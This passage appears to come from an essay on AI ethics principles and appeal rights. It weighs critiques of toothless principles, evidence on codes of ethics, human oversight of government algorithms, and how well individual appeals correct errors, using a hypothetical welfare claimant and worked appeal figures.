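Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word like "justice" to suit a product it has already designed. They are isolated because the technology industry, and the degrees that train its engineers, largely ignore ethics. They are toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop any of them. Munn thinks principles also do harm by diverting money and effort from better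 things, such as auditing.

The first of these charges is overstated, because people can disagree about the limits of a word and still agree on a great deal. They may disagree about whether a 30-day review is timely, but hardly anyone would defend a two-year one. The charge that principles are toothless is fair, but it is a reason to enforce them, not necessarily to abandon them. Auditing doesn't avoid the problem either, because an auditor who inspects Nadia's agency needs a standard, and somebody has to decide what claimants are owed before writing it.

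### Whether codes change what people do

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, including one based on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. About half of the participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. Their answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount from the other participants' answers on any of the dilemmas.

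This result, which critics of principles often cite, is weaker than it sounds. In a dilemma about collecting users' data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 44% of those who did not. With only 63 students, that gap could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of the code. Reading a code once for a questionnaire is also very different from working for an employer who enforces it. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

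Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that helps to explain the mixed findings. Across the studies it combined, codes had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. An agency should therefore expect little change from linking to Principle 7 on its website, but it might see some if it trains its reviewers to follow the principle and checks their decisions.

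None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the experiment had chosen to write the cheating software. They may have learned from the case, or just recognised which answer was expected. If they learned from it, teaching public servants about Robodebt may do more good than asking them to read eight principles.

Companies do keep some voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on how far they had kept the White House's 2023 commitments on AI. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The commitments were often vaguely worded, and nobody had created a way to monitor compliance. Outsiders had to rely on public information, so a low score could mean that a company had done little or disclosed little. A regulator could remove that doubt by requiring regular reports.

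### Why guidance fails to reach the people who build systems

Developers may agree with a principle and still not act on it. For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 people who worked with AI and interviewed six. In the survey, 91% considered ethical design very important. But the principles respondents most often recognised were privacy and security (41%), and only 7% recognised autonomy or solidarity. Morley and colleagues suggest that companies accept the cost of protecting privacy because data protection law requires it. If so, critics are right that much of companies' ethical practice depends on the law.

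Respondents also lacked practical help. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, although 28% thought they would be useful. Fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern. A developer who noticed that the payroll match could not detect duplicates might therefore have worried about it without telling anyone who could fix it. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and mailing lists, so respondents were probably more interested in ethics than most.

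More recent work has found similar problems. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), people who tried a practical ethics tool for autonomous driving often said its language was still too general. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 files in which developers give instructions to AI coding agents, which write and edit software. They found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files, concentrated on accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. But the statements mainly concerned developers and others involved in the project, whereas public frameworks aim to protect users and society. For example, an instruction to keep a record of changes helps the next programmer but gives someone like Nadia no way to object.

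More detailed guidance only partly solves the problem. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that turning a principle into instructions requires choices about values, which military guidance often leaves to local staff who may lack the expertise. More detailed instructions give more help with a particular case but are harder to reuse in others. Blanchard et al. also warn that measuring compliance only with numbers encourages organisations to comply superficially. If Nadia's agency judged its reviewers only by whether they finished within 49 days, reviewers could meet the target by confirming every refusal on the first day.

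### What principles can still do

Defenders of principles accept much of this criticism but think critics expect principles to do the job of laws. A principle can draw attention to a problem before anyone knows how to write a good rule about it. Even Mittelstadt agrees that AI principles have helped focus public debate.

Principles can also guide later law, as they did with Canada's directive and the American rules based on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Both governments might have written those rules anyway, but the principles gave them a starting point.

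Principles also leave room for context. A single detailed rule on appeals would probably be too strict for film recommendations or too weak for home loans. No set of rules covers every case. Suppose a claimant sends a payslip one day late. A reviewer who believes that people should be able to correct mistakes will look for a lawful way to consider it, while one who sees appeals as a nuisance will use the deadline to refuse it.

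These defences are convincing when a government follows the principle with rules. They do not help much when it treats the principle as a reason to wait, which is close to the use of ethics that worries Hagendorff. Australia did this in 2019, when it held that new regulation should come only after clear gaps had appeared.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Even an enforceable right to appeal has no effect until someone uses it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many lack the knowledge or money to use the right, and those who can use it may wait a long time while the harm continues.

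In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people with wrong decisions appeal and 60% of those win, 50 appeals lead to 30 corrections, and 970 wrong decisions remain. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| What changes | Appeals against wrong decisions | Decisions corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
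| Nothing | 50 | 30 | 970 |
| Every one of these appeals succeeds | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| 10% appeal instead of 5% | 100 | 60 | 940 |
| 50% appeal | 500 | 300 | 700 |
| The agency makes 900 wrong decisions instead of 1,000 | 45 | 27 | 873 |
| An appeal reveals a fault behind 400 of the errors, and the agency corrects them all | 50 | 418 | 582 |

Only 50 people appealed and 30 of them were helped, so better reviewers could help at most another 20. Many more people could appeal, so clear notices and free advice could do more than better reviews. But more people with correct decisions would also appeal, and the agency would have to pay for those reviews too. Preventing a tenth of the errors would spare 100 people, more than three times as many as the original appeals helped. Tracing a shared fault would help even more people, but only if many of the errors have the same cause.

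Corrections can also be unequally distributed even when 60% of appeals succeed. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people have time, confidence and someone to help them, and the other 500 do not. In the first group, 40 appeal and 26 win, while in the second, 10 appeal and 4 win. The agency can still report that 60% of appeals succeeded, even though the people with help received 26 of the 30 corrections.

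It is rarely known how many decisions were wrong, but figures from American health insurance give some idea of the problem. Private insurers run many of the plans in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and must report to the federal government how often they refuse to approve treatment in advance. In 2023 they refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals (roughly 374,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those (roughly 306,000). Nobody contested the other 2.8 million refusals. If even one in nine of these was wrong, there were more wrong refusals that nobody contested than refusals reversed on appeal.

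The insurers' figures do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff. Some refusals were probably reversed because a doctor sent in missing paperwork, and those refusals may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. As with Australia's aged-care reviews, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% is weak evidence about the uncontested refusals.

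### Whether a human in the process helps

Governments often try to reduce the need for appeals by having a person check the software's result first. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms. They often defer to a computer when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can make matters worse by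 leading people to trust a wrong recommendation. However, staff using a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania caught many of its errors.

Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that human review is not real. This could encourage officials to overrule the software just to appear independent. If the software makes the right yes-or-no decision in 95 of 100 cases and officials overrule it in 20, at least 15 of their changes are mistakes.

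The second objection in Green's article is that human oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The officer who approved Nadia's refusal in a batch of 300 would be easy to blame, although someone more senior chose the software and decided how many files the officer had to process.

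Green extends the criticism to people who review decisions afterwards, but how well it applies to them depends on the type of mistake. The evidence is mostly about people judging whether a prediction or a match is right. Checking Nadia's payslip is much easier than that, while reviewing a fraud score would be about as hard as the judges' task.

When Green wrote, none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight precisely. Britain's draft guidance and Colorado's new act have since come closer to doing so by requiring reviewers to have training, authority and access to the evidence. But a reviewer can meet these requirements and still make poor decisions, so agencies would need to test whether the reviews improve results.

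### Ways to fix the system

Green would have much of the scrutiny take place before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to write a report justifying the algorithm and giving evidence that any human oversight works. It could not proceed until the public had reviewed the report and the proposal had won democratic approval. In the invented example, this could reduce the 1,000 errors before anyone had to appeal. However, the process would take time, and the public might approve a system that was cheap for most taxpayers but harsh on a minority of claimants.

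In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue for collective challenges but point out that a threat to a widely shared interest may not get majority support if it mainly affects a marginalised group. Consultations have the same weakness when an organisation chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. People outside the organisation therefore need a way to oppose its decisions.

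Cohen and Suzor, writing mainly about AI companies, identify three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, no single body can hold all the power, and outsiders need some information from sources other than the organisation. If the payroll fault affected 4,000 people, Nadia would need a way to find some of the others, a body independent of the agency to hear them, and separate evidence of how often the match failed. A welfare group could pool people's money to hire an expert none of them could afford alone. But organising also takes money and time, and Cohen and Suzor say that companies that want more participation will probably have to help pay for it.

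Audits can find errors without waiting for a complaint. An auditor could check 200 of the agency's 10,000 decisions at random and expect to find about 20 wrong ones, including some affecting people who would never appeal. But the agency might then do nothing about them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns of gaps in the processes for making organisations change their algorithms after an audit, but does not see them as a reason to abandon audits.

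A regulator with the right powers could order the change. It could also start an investigation without waiting for a complaint, which would help people who are afraid to complain about an agency they depend on. The weakness is that the regulator may lack the capacity to do this work, which is already a concern in Colorado and Britain.

The most direct way to connect individual appeals with systemic faults is a duty to fix the system. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for remedies that correct both outcomes and rules, although without much detail. For Nadia's agency, such a duty might require it to:

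- record why it changed her decision
- search for other claimants with duplicated payments
- reopen their cases without waiting for them to apply
- correct the software and publish what it found

The duty should apply whenever the agency changes a decision, not only when it loses an appeal. Otherwise the agency could pay Nadia as soon as she complained and leave the fault unfixed, much as the government did when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt under Robodebt. Agencies might also describe every error as a one-off, so an independent reviewer should check a sample of their explanations.

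### What individual appeals add

None of these alternatives can replace an appeal for someone who has received a wrong decision. If an auditor checks 200 of 10,000 files, the chance that Nadia's is among them is 2%. A regulator may reasonably accept a 1% error rate, but 100 of those 10,000 files would still contain wrong decisions. A class action might pay Nadia years later, but she needs $600 this fortnight.

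She may also have information that nobody else has. An auditor who saw an income of $1,280 in the payroll file might find nothing odd about it, but Nadia knows what she earned. If the agency passes on the information in her appeal, the auditor can learn of a kind of error that the original tests missed.

Appeals can matter even when people lose. Abiri draws on research showing that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision when an authority explains it clearly and treats them with respect. If a reviewer tells a claimant that her income was over the limit, she may be disappointed without feeling that a machine has dismissed her.

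But a polite process can also make a bad system look acceptable. Green has a similar worry about human oversight. Abiri discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify one company having so much power over public debate. Similarly, a good reviewer can correct Nadia's income without asking whether the agency should refuse people because of a payroll match.
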